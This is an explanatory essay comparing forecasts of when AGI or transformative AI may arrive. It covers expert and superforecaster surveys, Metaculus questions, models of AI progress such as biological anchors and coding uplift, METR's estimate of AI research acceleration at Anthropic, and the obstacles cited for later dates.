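| Date of reading | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 |
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
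| February 2026 | 2029 | April 2033 | – |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | – |
| July 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

The median was 2030 in February 2025, 2033 in February 2026 and 2030 again in July 2026. Some of this movement may reflect changes in who was forecasting, since the number of forecasters grew from about 1,400 to 1,900 over the period. But the drop of more than two years between February and July 2026 is too large for a few new forecasters to explain, and it came well before the forecasts of November 2026.

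A companion question asks about a "weakly general" system, with easier criteria such as solving the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam from a picture. In 2023 the community expected such a system in January 2026, according to the technology news site The Decoder. By July 2026 the forecast had moved twenty months later, to September 2027, while most other AI forecasts moved earlier over the same period.

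The Metaculus medians need no conversion, because users can put probability on dates beyond the question's range. In February 2025, they put only 1.7% after 2199, a category that includes "never". A fair comparison with LEAP therefore uses the experts' overall median of about 2057 rather than 2050, so the two groups differ by about 27 years rather than 20.

The two questions define AGI differently, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of this size. LEAP's AGI must beat strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, which is harder than passing a Turing test, but it needs no robotic skill. The groups also disagree about whether AGI will arrive at all. LEAP's median expert gives a 20% chance that the panel will not have recognised AGI by 2100, while Metaculus users give almost no chance that it will fail to arrive within the next century.

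### One definition, two groups of superforecasters

Two groups of superforecasters have answered Metaculus's question, or one very close to it, so their disagreement cannot come from the definition of AGI. In a 2022 tournament on the risk of human extinction or similar catastrophe, the median forecast of 33 superforecasters was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team with an unusually good forecasting record, gave about a 28% chance by 2030.

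80,000 Hours gives two possible reasons for the gap. The first is that ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety itself had given considerably later dates in 2022. The second is that Samotsvety's members had studied AI much more closely. This may have improved their judgement, but people who choose to study AI are more likely to have already thought it important.

By 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. Four years earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given a 25% chance by 2048. The forecasters and definitions differed, so the comparison shows the direction of change better than its size.

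### AI safety leaders

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, answered a survey about AGI. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing the work better and more cheaply than people. As in the survey of AI researchers, they asked respondents to judge feasibility, not adoption. They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to publication.

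The median respondent gave a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. Half of the respondents chose a year between 2031 and 2036 for the 50% chance, and nobody chose one later than 2045. The definition requires capable robots, since more than a tenth of jobs involve physical work. One respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier for computer-based jobs alone.

The definition is close to the full automation of labour, which the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of happening by 2116. Most of the 83-year gap between the two surveys is probably because different groups of people answered them, but the surveys were also two years of progress apart, and the last 10% of occupations may be the hardest to automate.

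Several readers criticised the survey on those grounds. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to make a career of studying its dangers, so few such people will be at a meeting of AI safety leaders. People who worry mainly about AI's present harms tend to call their field AI ethics and would be unlikely to attend. One critic added that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays by prominent people who held those ideas, and then polled them. An organiser accepted that the invitations favoured certain views, but thought many people had answered before reading the essays.

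Another critic argued that the survey understates how uncertain AGI's arrival is, and compared it with the forecasts that members of the AI Futures Project held in January 2026. Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, were 2027 and 2195. The summit's range of 2031 to 2036 isn't comparable to his, because it describes how the medians of 59 people differed, and each of them could have had a distribution as wide as Kokotajlo's.

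The critic then made a better comparison, with the researchers surveyed in 2023. The middle half of their medians for automating all tasks or occupations ran from about 2045 to some time after 2120. By comparison, the summit's attendees, whose range was five years, held very similar views. The summit survey is a fair record of what AI safety leaders believed in early 2026, but not a good measure of how much informed people disagree.

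### Comparing the groups

The dates are easier to compare once LEAP's conditional dates are converted to unconditional ones. The method that gave 2057 for the experts' 50% year gives about 2042 for their 25% year. 80,000 Hours reports only the early part of the distribution for the two earlier groups of superforecasters.

| Group | When they answered | 25% chance of AGI by | 50% chance of AGI by |
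|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | about 2042 | about 2057 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 2030 | 2033 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2048 | – |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | about 2029 | – |

The earliest dates come from groups that people join because they are interested in AI. Metaculus forecasters are volunteers, and 80,000 Hours suspects that those who forecast AGI are unusually interested in AI. The institute chose LEAP's experts for their standing in a field, which brought in economists and academics who might never have volunteered a date. LEAP's sample is not neutral either, because its largest group works on AI policy, some at organisations devoted to AI.

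An interest in AI does not explain every early forecast. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of the people it surveyed, whose profession has much broader concerns than AI, expect "AGI-like systems" within a few years. That wording is too loose for the forecast to be placed in the table.

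Rewards for accuracy differ less between the groups than they first appear to, because scoring gives forecasters little incentive to be accurate about AGI. LEAP and Metaculus both score forecasts, which gives their members a reason to report what they believe rather than what sounds impressive. The summit's organisers wanted to learn how attendees thought the field should spend its resources, not who forecast best. But someone who answers 2060 will wait decades for a result, and Metaculus has scheduled its question to close in 2199. *About FRI* lists ways to "incentivize truthful long-run forecasts" among the institute's research projects, and there is no standard solution yet.

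These groups' short-range forecasts can already be checked, and so far the people who follow AI closely have been more accurate. Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026 superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls AI "a forecasting anomaly", a field in which methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail. This is a reason to give superforecasters' dates less weight than their record on other subjects would justify, though underestimating progress over the next year does not prove that someone is also underestimating progress by 2050.

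All the dates in the table are also older than the November 2026 forecasts. Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts after METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Until then, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had given only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. LEAP's experts answered six months before METR's estimate, and the safety leaders answered nine months before it.

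## What do models of AI progress predict?

Models of AI progress calculate dates from other quantities, such as the price of computing power or the speed at which engineers work, whereas surveys collect dates that people already have in mind. Anyone who doubts a model's result can therefore look for the input they would change. The best-known current model comes from the AI Futures Project, which in its August 2026 update expected AI to take over coding between late 2027 and early 2030.

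### Biological anchors

The most influential earlier model comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, and then when a developer would be able to afford it.

Nobody could measure the computing power needed, so Cotra used biology to estimate a range. Her lowest estimate was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Her highest was the computation all nervous systems performed in the course of evolution, roughly 10^17 times as much. Her estimates for training neural networks of about the brain's size fell in between. She weighted the estimates to produce a probability distribution over the computing power needed, then projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, budgets would grow and algorithms would improve.

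Suppose that training a transformative AI takes about ten billion times as much computing power as the largest training run of 2020. If cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms together multiply effective computing power by ten every three years, developers will reach that level after thirty years, in 2050. If each tenfold increase takes two years, they will reach it in 2040. Cotra's median forecast was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Her estimate of how fast algorithms improve later proved much too low.

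### The AI Futures Model

Unlike Cotra's model, which made little use of what AI could already do, the AI Futures Model projects forward from current systems. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Later milestones include the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

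The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Halving the computing power an algorithm needs therefore counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Researchers find better algorithms by having ideas and running experiments. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more of the research, so each improvement can help produce the next.

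To get a date, the forecasters must decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. At first they used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how much the date depended on their judgement. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. He had also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. At that rate, the lower requirement alone removes log2(3), or about 1.6, doublings and brings the date forward by about six months. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

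The authors were never sure which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. In August 2026 they added two other ways to set the requirement, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They trust uplift most because it is clearer how much uplift an Automated Coder would imply. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date.

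### Working out a date from coding uplift

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a version of the uplift method simple enough to work by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to an engineer's speed, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. The simple version assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals:

months to wait = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

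Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2x today, an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The part that AI adds, which is the uplift minus 1, must grow from 1 to 19. That takes log2(19), or about 4.2, doublings, which is about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

Estimates of today's uplift vary widely. An earlier METR study found only 1.04x to 1.2x, although METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an internal survey in April 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research doubted that figure. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guessed about 1.75x for research engineering and 1.55x for research work overall. The table changes one of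 Kokotajlo's inputs at a time.

| Input changed | Months to wait | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.75x | 23 | July 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 42 | March 2030 |
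| Uplift needed is 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 100x | 33 | May 2029 |

Raising the uplift needed from 20x to 100x adds only a year, because the last few doublings are so large. The doubling time matters most, because doubling it exactly doubles the time needed to reach a given uplift.

The doubling time is also hard to measure. Anthropic's staff surveys showed coding uplift rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model was unusually far above the company's trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Overestimating uplift by a constant factor would not distort the survey trend much, but growing enthusiasm among staff would.

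A survey by METR (2026) suggests a slower trend. Participants estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. The value added by AI therefore took about seven months to double in the first year, but would take about twenty months in the second. With a doubling time of twenty months, the simple model gives late 2033. This is not a direct test of Kokotajlo's inputs, because the estimates are for the value of people's work and not their coding speed, for which the same participants reported a median of 3x. But it shows that people who already found AI very useful did not all expect the exponential growth the model assumes.

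Even with accurate inputs, the simple model leaves out the feedback from AI to its own development. The full model includes this feedback, so uplift grows faster as AI gets closer to the Automated Coder milestone. This is one reason Kokotajlo's own median in August was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple model's date.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

All of these figures describe how fast individuals work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's autumn 2026 study of how fast a whole company was improving its models. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use.

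METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

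When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If progress is 1.4 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.32 times as fast. That is close to the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If progress is instead 1.9 times as fast, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast, which almost nobody had predicted.

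Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, infers that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

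Some outside calculations also suggest a large effect. Thomas Kwa of METR started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) found that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. But he had to assume that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

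Anthropic meets its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" when AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In early November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) similarly found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were already past the company's early warning threshold. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the review.

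### Why doubling progress is so hard

Doubling the speed at which a company's models improve requires much more than doubling its researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) explains why in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

First, researchers produce only part of the progress, and the rest comes from training on more computing power. Suppose algorithms and training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. To double the total from two to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, depending on the original shares. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

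Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of each. Making that progress 2 to 3 times faster then requires labour to speed up 4 to 9 times, if computing power for experiments stays on its old trend.

Finally, faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra roughly estimates the total labour uplift at 10x, as if every researcher had ten days to work for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff had informally reported 12x. Cotra writes that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

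### The forecast of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive.

| Method | SAR arrives |
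|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

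These dates are close together but not independent. They rely heavily on Anthropic's own data and METR's reading of it, so an error there would affect several of them at once. The authors obtained the February date by keeping only the small fraction of runs that happened to match the new evidence, and those runs may have matched it for the wrong reasons. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026, the date moved later. They could not say with confidence why their model had been so wrong.

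The authors weighed these results with other evidence and forecast SAR in 2027 and a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the authors call for an industry-wide pause in the same post. If companies paused and SAR did not appear in 2027, that would not make the forecast wrong.

The condition also makes it harder to compare the group's forecasts over time. Until August 2026 the authors had not agreed on whether to allow for a slowdown, and some assumed there would be none while their published notes implied the opposite. A small change in dates between updates may therefore reflect a change in the question.

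### Objections to a date in 2027

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind within three weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that AI research will be automated soon. They doubt that an automated researcher, however good, can quickly produce an AI that beats top experts in law or medicine, since that may require data from those fields that nobody has collected. METR did not study that step, so its findings give them no reason to change their view.

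The usual reply is that a SAR would do the remaining work itself. Mowshowitz expects a short gap because once AI can do the research, it can build better AI. This answers the objection only if the remaining work is research. If a medical AI needs to learn from the results of treatments that take years, faster researchers cannot shorten the wait by much.

Tadepalli's other main objection is that extra compute for experiments may explain much of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But METR did not rule out compute used for experiments, and a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to give them more of it. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli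 (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that allowing for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. On METR's figure of 1.9, AI would then account for a speed-up of less than 1.45, not 1.7.

He also thinks the uplift that Anthropic's staff report is too large to believe. In Greenblatt's model, progress in algorithms is proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45. Tadepalli had earlier used a labour speed-up of 7x, well below the 12x from the staff polls. Under this model, if AI gave Anthropic a 7x speed-up, the company could lose a fraction f of its experimental compute and still progress as fast as it would without AI, where 7^0.55 × (1 − f)^0.45 = 1. This makes f about 91%. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's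 computing power to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same formula, that implies a speed-up of only 1.3x.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. OpenAI's researchers compared the newest AI with a slightly older one that was already useful, rather than with no AI, so their total speed-up must be larger than 1.3x. They also work at a different company. Still, the gap between 1.3x and 12x is a good reason not to treat the staff polls as confirming Cotra's 10x, especially since staff answered them with emoji reactions and METR itself considered them very loose evidence.

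The case for an early SAR does not depend entirely on those polls. Lifland and colleagues' extrapolation of research taste gives 2027 even if automation causes no further acceleration. That date requires Anthropic to keep up its recent pace, whatever the cause, but the cause affects how long the pace can last. Gains from automation might sustain themselves, whereas a company can't keep buying computing power at an ever faster rate.

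Other forecasters accept much of the evidence but give later dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a realistic possibility. He also notes that small changes in an exponential trend can move its end date a long way.

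The economist Ege Erdil is more doubtful than Kokotajlo, whom he debated in late November on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Both agreed that even a 20% chance called for serious preparation.

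### The probability left after 2030

The modellers' own distributions have long tails. In January 2026, Lifland's 10th to 90th percentile range for superintelligence was 2028 to 2165. Kokotajlo's was 2027 to 2195, even though his median for TED-AI was about 2030.

The forecasts of August 2026 for the Automated Coder, a much easier milestone, have the same shape.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Chance left after January 2030 |
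|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | just over 10% |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 40% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 50% |

The simple uplift calculation cannot easily produce a date such as October 2070. To reach that date with Kokotajlo's other inputs, uplift would have to take more than ten years to double, and nobody has measured a trend nearly that slow. The late dates come mostly from the chance that the trend breaks down or the model is wrong. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%, largely because of obstacles he might not have thought of. Lifland also sets his dates later than the model's, to allow for mistakes in it and a possible shortage of training data. He did the same with the group's previous model, whose date for a superhuman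 coder was December 2028, and he now thinks his own forecast of 2030 was better.

The November update moved much of this probability into 2027. A 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 leaves 35% to 65% for 2028 and later, including never, so each author's chance of a date after 2030 must be smaller than their remainder. If that remainder halved every three years, for example, 18% to 33% would be left at the end of 2030. A fatter tail, like the ones these authors gave in January and August, would leave more, as would any chance of a deliberate slowdown.

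## Why do some forecasters expect dates after 2040?

Most forecasters who expect human-level AI after 2040 accept that AI has improved quickly. They think progress will be slowed by an obstacle that does not yet show in the trends, such as a missing scientific idea or a shortage of electricity. Some obstacles would delay what AI can do. Others, such as slow adoption by firms, would delay only its effect on economic growth, so they are not a reason to expect AGI late.

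| Obstacle | What it would delay | Forecasts it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Missing breakthroughs | Capability | All |
| Work that is slow or hard to check | Capability outside AI research | TED-AI, AGI and HLMI, but not SAR |
| Physical work | Capability of robots | HLMI, full automation of labour, Metaculus's AGI question |
| Limits on chips, power and money | Capability and effect | All |
| Slow adoption by firms | Effect only | Economic growth, and TAI if the definition requires the change to happen |
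| Deliberate slowdown | Either or both | All except those that assume no slowdown |

### Missing breakthroughs

Many researchers think human-level AI needs abilities that current methods cannot produce, however much computing power companies add. If they are right, somebody must first discover a new method, and nobody can plan when that will happen. A forecaster who accepts both points should put a good deal of probability on the 2040s and later.

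The most often cited evidence is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, two thirds of them academics and about a fifth of them students (AAAI, 2025). Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. For example, 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other AI with a body. The 76% may therefore be a share of only those who chose the AGI questions.

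The survey question also didn't include a date, and a person can believe that a new idea is necessary and still expect it soon. *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay, argues that today's language models are not AGI and that AGI will come from a method nobody has discovered yet. It still guesses that AGI will arrive in "probably 5–25 years", because it also argues that getting from that discovery to superintelligence would take very little further research.

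Some of the gaps that researchers named in early 2025 have since narrowed. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists these gaps as long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events and causal reasoning. AI has improved at long tasks faster than forecasters expected. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours, but before the survey closed, METR had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

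The claim that AI cannot do original mathematics is also out of date. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd dates the first solution to September 2026.

Continual learning is still a serious gap in AI models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits how productive they are at work. He thinks it is "totally wrong" that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar jobs. Yet he expects superintelligence by 2030, because he expects AI to speed up the research that builds better AI. How long a missing breakthrough delays transformative AI therefore depends largely on how much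 AI can help find it.

### How much AI can speed up its own development

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, doubts that AI's help with AI research will be enough to cause a runaway acceleration. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest.

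Suppose each unit of AI progress leads to r further units, because better AI makes research faster. Each of those leads to r more, so the total is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − r) as long as r is below 1. At r = 1 the sum has no limit and progress sustains itself. If, as he estimates, the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to reach r = 1, then r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and self-improvement adds only 11% to 25% to the progress that people and new chips would have produced.

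Naam also wrote in September 2026 that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's study of Anthropic, published soon afterwards, found some. If AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues inferred, the same formula gives an r of about 0.41, and the feedback would need to be only 2.4 times as strong to run away. With Tadepalli's lower figure of 1.45, r is about 0.31 and the feedback would need to be 3.2 times as strong. The comparison is crude, because the formula describes the pace of progress once it has settled, while METR studied one company over about a year. But it suggests that the feedback is stronger than Naam estimated and still too weak to run away.

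The feedback could also weaken as projects grow. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, a newsletter essay, predicts that as a company assigns more computing power and AI agents to a problem, more of their work will be wasted or repeated. It borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) introduces a paper on the same question by two METR researchers and seven other economists, which works through several simple models of how AI may accelerate AI research.

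Even if Naam is right, human-level AI could arrive well before 2040. He argues only against a sudden explosion, and expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the essay, wrote in his introduction that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" with or without an explosion. Forecasters who expect a date after 2040 need another reason to think steady progress won't produce human-level AI by then.

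### Work that is slow or hard to check

Some forecasters expect transformative AI after 2040 partly because companies can train AI most easily on tasks a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass a test. A legal strategy or a business plan may take years to succeed or fail, and even then experts may disagree about why. AI could therefore automate AI research long before it outperforms lawyers, doctors and managers.

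Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, observes that the AI industry has narrowed its aim from general intelligence to coding and AI research. He calls it "a natural inference" that superintelligence in every field would arrive shortly after AI research is automated. Tadepalli objected to the 2027 forecast because going from automated research to superintelligence in every field may require data nobody has collected. Suppose a skill takes ten rounds of trial and correction, and each round takes two years to produce results. An AI that starts in 2027 will master the skill in 2047, however many copies work in parallel.

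A young doctor, however, learns mostly from textbooks, colleagues and other doctors' past cases. An AI that learned as efficiently as people do could use the same records, so this obstacle is serious mainly if the breakthrough in learning does not come.

Forecast dates depend heavily on definitions. LEAP's AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single profession with slow feedback could delay it by years but would hardly affect SAR.

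### Physical work

Robots can practise for millions of hours in simulation, but a robot that works well in a simulated kitchen may fail in a real one. AAAI's March 2025 report notes that robots now learn from very large numbers of simulated and physical trials, and raises the question of whether simulators can become realistic enough for most of the training. If robots need many more physical trials, progress will depend on how quickly companies can build and run robots. According to the report, there is no apparent intrinsic obstacle to robots with human-level abilities, but it gives no date for them.

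Manufacturing could cause a further delay in economic effects, but not in HLMI, which requires only that the work be feasible. If factories built 100,000 general-purpose robots in 2028 and doubled their output every year, they would not have built a billion until 2041. But the first 100,000 would already show that the work was feasible.

### Chips, power and money

AI has improved partly because developers have used more and more computing power, and that growth cannot continue indefinitely. If a company's largest training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year, its largest run will cost $243 billion after five years and over $2 trillion after seven. Shortages of power stations or chip factories could stop the growth in computing power sooner.

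How much a slowdown in computing power would delay AGI depends on how far AI still has to go. Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, with more chips and better algorithms contributing equally. AGI would then arrive in three years, in late 2029. If the supply of computing power stopped growing now and algorithms improved at the same rate, AGI would take six years. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need computing power for experiments. If they improved half as fast, AGI would take twelve years, arriving in late 2038.

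So even a complete halt in the growth of computing power would not move this forecast past 2040. For someone who thinks AGI needs a million times today's effective compute, the same halt would move the date from 2032 to 2050. The usual reply is that investors will keep paying while AI earns money, and that better algorithms will get more out of each chip. Both are plausible for the next few years, but neither removes the limit.

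### Slow adoption, and what economists expect

Economists have given the most detailed forecasts of what would happen if AI became highly capable but its effects took decades to spread. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists and several other groups for two forecasts of US economic growth, one overall and one assuming rapid AI progress by 2030 (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). In the rapid scenario, which resembles LEAP's, AI must do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do.

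| Group | Annual growth, 2045 to 2049 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast for that scenario was 3.5% annual growth, which would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than their overall forecast would. But growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, so the typical economist, like LEAP's panelists, does not expect anything like a second industrial revolution within twenty years of such progress.

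These forecasters' most common reason was that firms adopt new technologies slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Some thought rapid progress might reduce growth by causing unrest or putting many people out of work.

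The best reply is that AI could help install itself, which electricity could not. A firm that bought electric motors had to redesign its factory around them, but an AI that learned a job the way a new employee does could fit into the existing firm. Patel's point about missing learning abilities supports this. If firms use AI less than its test scores would suggest because it can't yet learn on the job, then slow adoption today is partly due to limited capability and could speed up once AI can learn that way. Physical industries would still need time to build machines, and regulated ones would still need approval.

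Economists who study the question disagree far more than the medians suggest. Karger and colleagues cite one estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the near term, and another, by Erdil and a co-author, that gives about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

Karger and colleagues found that this disagreement was mostly about what capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it would arrive. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes their finding that differences between the scenarios for AI progress explained only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts. A rough calculation shows why. If rapid progress has a 14% chance and adds one percentage point to growth, it contributes 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12 to the variance. The economists' combined forecast for 2030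 has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, or a variance of about 2.25, so the scenarios account for about 5% of it. The scenario would matter far more to someone who expected rapid progress to add ten points. The small share reflects the economists' belief that even very capable AI will change growth only modestly.

The survey represents economists imperfectly. Only two of the 69 respondents were in the group Karger and colleagues call well-known economists, and the respondents were younger than the people invited. Adjusting for experience and location made little difference to the results.

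### Deliberate slowdown

Governments or companies could also delay AI deliberately. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on whether to slow or pause progress. A pause would affect nearly every date, because it could stop companies from training more capable systems, selling them, or both.

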